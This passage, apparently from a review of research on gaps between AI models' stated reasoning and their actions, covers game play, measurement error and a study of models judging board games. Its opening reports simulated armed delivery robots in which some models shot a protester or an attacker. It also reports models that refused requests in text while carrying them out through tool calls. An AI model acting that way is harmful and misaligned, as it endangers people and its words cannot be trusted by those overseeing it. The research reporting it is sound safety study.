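Even when a model clearly understood the scene, people may disagree about whether it acted wrongly. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlled an armed delivery robot in a simulation. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then continued the delivery. Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30. Some people would defend shooting the attacker to protect the worker, but hardly anyone would defend shooting the protester. Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2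 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

Models can also say one thing and do another without controlling a robot. Many agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands that make other software do something. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found that each sometimes refused a request in its text while carrying it out with a tool call. When the prompt included extra safety instructions, 219 such cases remained. Errors in visual perception can't explain these cases, and neither can a difference between prompts, because the refusal and the action were responses to the same request.

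*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to look for a cause inside the network. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Strengthening the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so a weak signal is at most part of the explanation.

### Good advice and poor play

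Models also play games worse than their own advice would suggest, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. In a case from *VideoGameBench* (2025), the model Llama 4 Maverick wrote that the door of a room was to the bottom left, and later that it should leave through the door. It then pressed "down" repeatedly without lining up with the door, and never got out.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured the gap between a model's reasoning and its actions in a simple gambling task, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. The experimenters told the model to follow a standard rule, which adds a bonus to each option's average reward so far and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options the model has tried less often. The model's written calculation identified the right option 89% of the time, but even when it had done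 so, the model often chose the best of the options it had already tried instead.

In games against an opponent, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares what a model earns with what it could have earned by acting on its own beliefs:

*gap = payoff of the best reply to the model's belief − payoff the model gets*

Suppose a model correctly believes that its opponent in rock, paper, scissors plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, always playing paper earns an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round. A model that earns 0.1 gets 0.3 less per round than it would by acting on its belief. The paper found this kind of gap both for beliefs that the experimenters read from the network's internal activity and for beliefs that the model wrote down. The written beliefs are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the experimenters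 interpreting the network's activity correctly.

This kind of gap can come from poor execution. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write a correct algorithm but make mistakes when they carry it out themselves, and notes that running the algorithm as a program avoids the problem. For the same reason, several models balanced a robot better with a program than by choosing each force. Poor execution doesn't explain every case, though. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three examples from a grid world in which a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved in that direction, even though choosing another would have required no calculation.

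Part of a reported gap may also be a measurement error. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decision a model stated with the action it took. When a program searched the model's free text for the decision, the two differed in 26.4% of cases for a Haiku model and 22.0% for a Flash-Lite model. When the program read the decision from an explicit tag, they differed in only 0.7% and 1.8%. These agents nearly always did what they said they would, and the program had often misread their free text. The gambling result is less vulnerable to this error, because misreading the model's calculation would usually make it look wrong and lower the 89%.

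### Judging a game before playing it

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models about whole games instead of moves. They used 121 two-player board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe with different board sizes or winning conditions. More than 450 people, about 20 for each game and question, predicted how a game would turn out or how fun it would be before playing it. Each model answered the same questions 20 times.

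For 78 of the games, Collins and colleagues could estimate the result under the best possible play by both sides. The table shows how well each set of predictions matched these estimates. *R²* is the share of the variation in the results that the predictions account for, and a prediction counts as close if it is within half a point on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Source of the prediction | *R²* | Close predictions |
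|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering at once | 0.31 | 60% |
| GPT-4, with written reasoning | 0.38 | 59% |
| Simulated games with random moves | 0.39 | 57% |
| People | 0.62 | 69% |
| o3 | 0.71 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 88% |
| Program that searches ahead | 0.89 | 91% |

GPT-4's immediate answers were no better a guide than watching two players move at random. The reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 did better than people. GPT-5 came closest to the correct results but matched people's predictions less well than o3 did. It was also harder to get GPT-5 to imitate a beginner than to get o3 to reason like an expert. GPT-5 is therefore the better judge of who should win, but not of what new players will expect.

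Asking a model to judge whether a game is fair tests reasoning that its record of wins doesn't show. On a five-by-five board, the player who moves first can force three in a row, so winning from that side is weak evidence of skill. To recognise that the game is unfair, a model has to consider what both players could do, and it has to do so before making any moves. People do the same when they decide whether a game is worth their time.

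There is no correct answer to how fun a game is, so the models' ratings can only be compared with people's. Models that answered without written reasoning matched people's ratings poorly. Reasoning models did better, but newer ones did not consistently beat older ones. Reasoning models also usually spent much less time on how fun a game was than on who was likely to win, although the question about fun is vaguer.

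A good prediction doesn't prove that a model can play the game. The model may have compared the game with a familiar one. In its visible reasoning, DeepSeek R1 played through possible moves less often than it used other methods, such as analogy. Collins and colleagues collected only judgements from the language models. A matched test would have each model play the games it judged, from both sides and against a strong opponent. This would show whether a model that correctly predicts a win for the first player can also win when it moves first.
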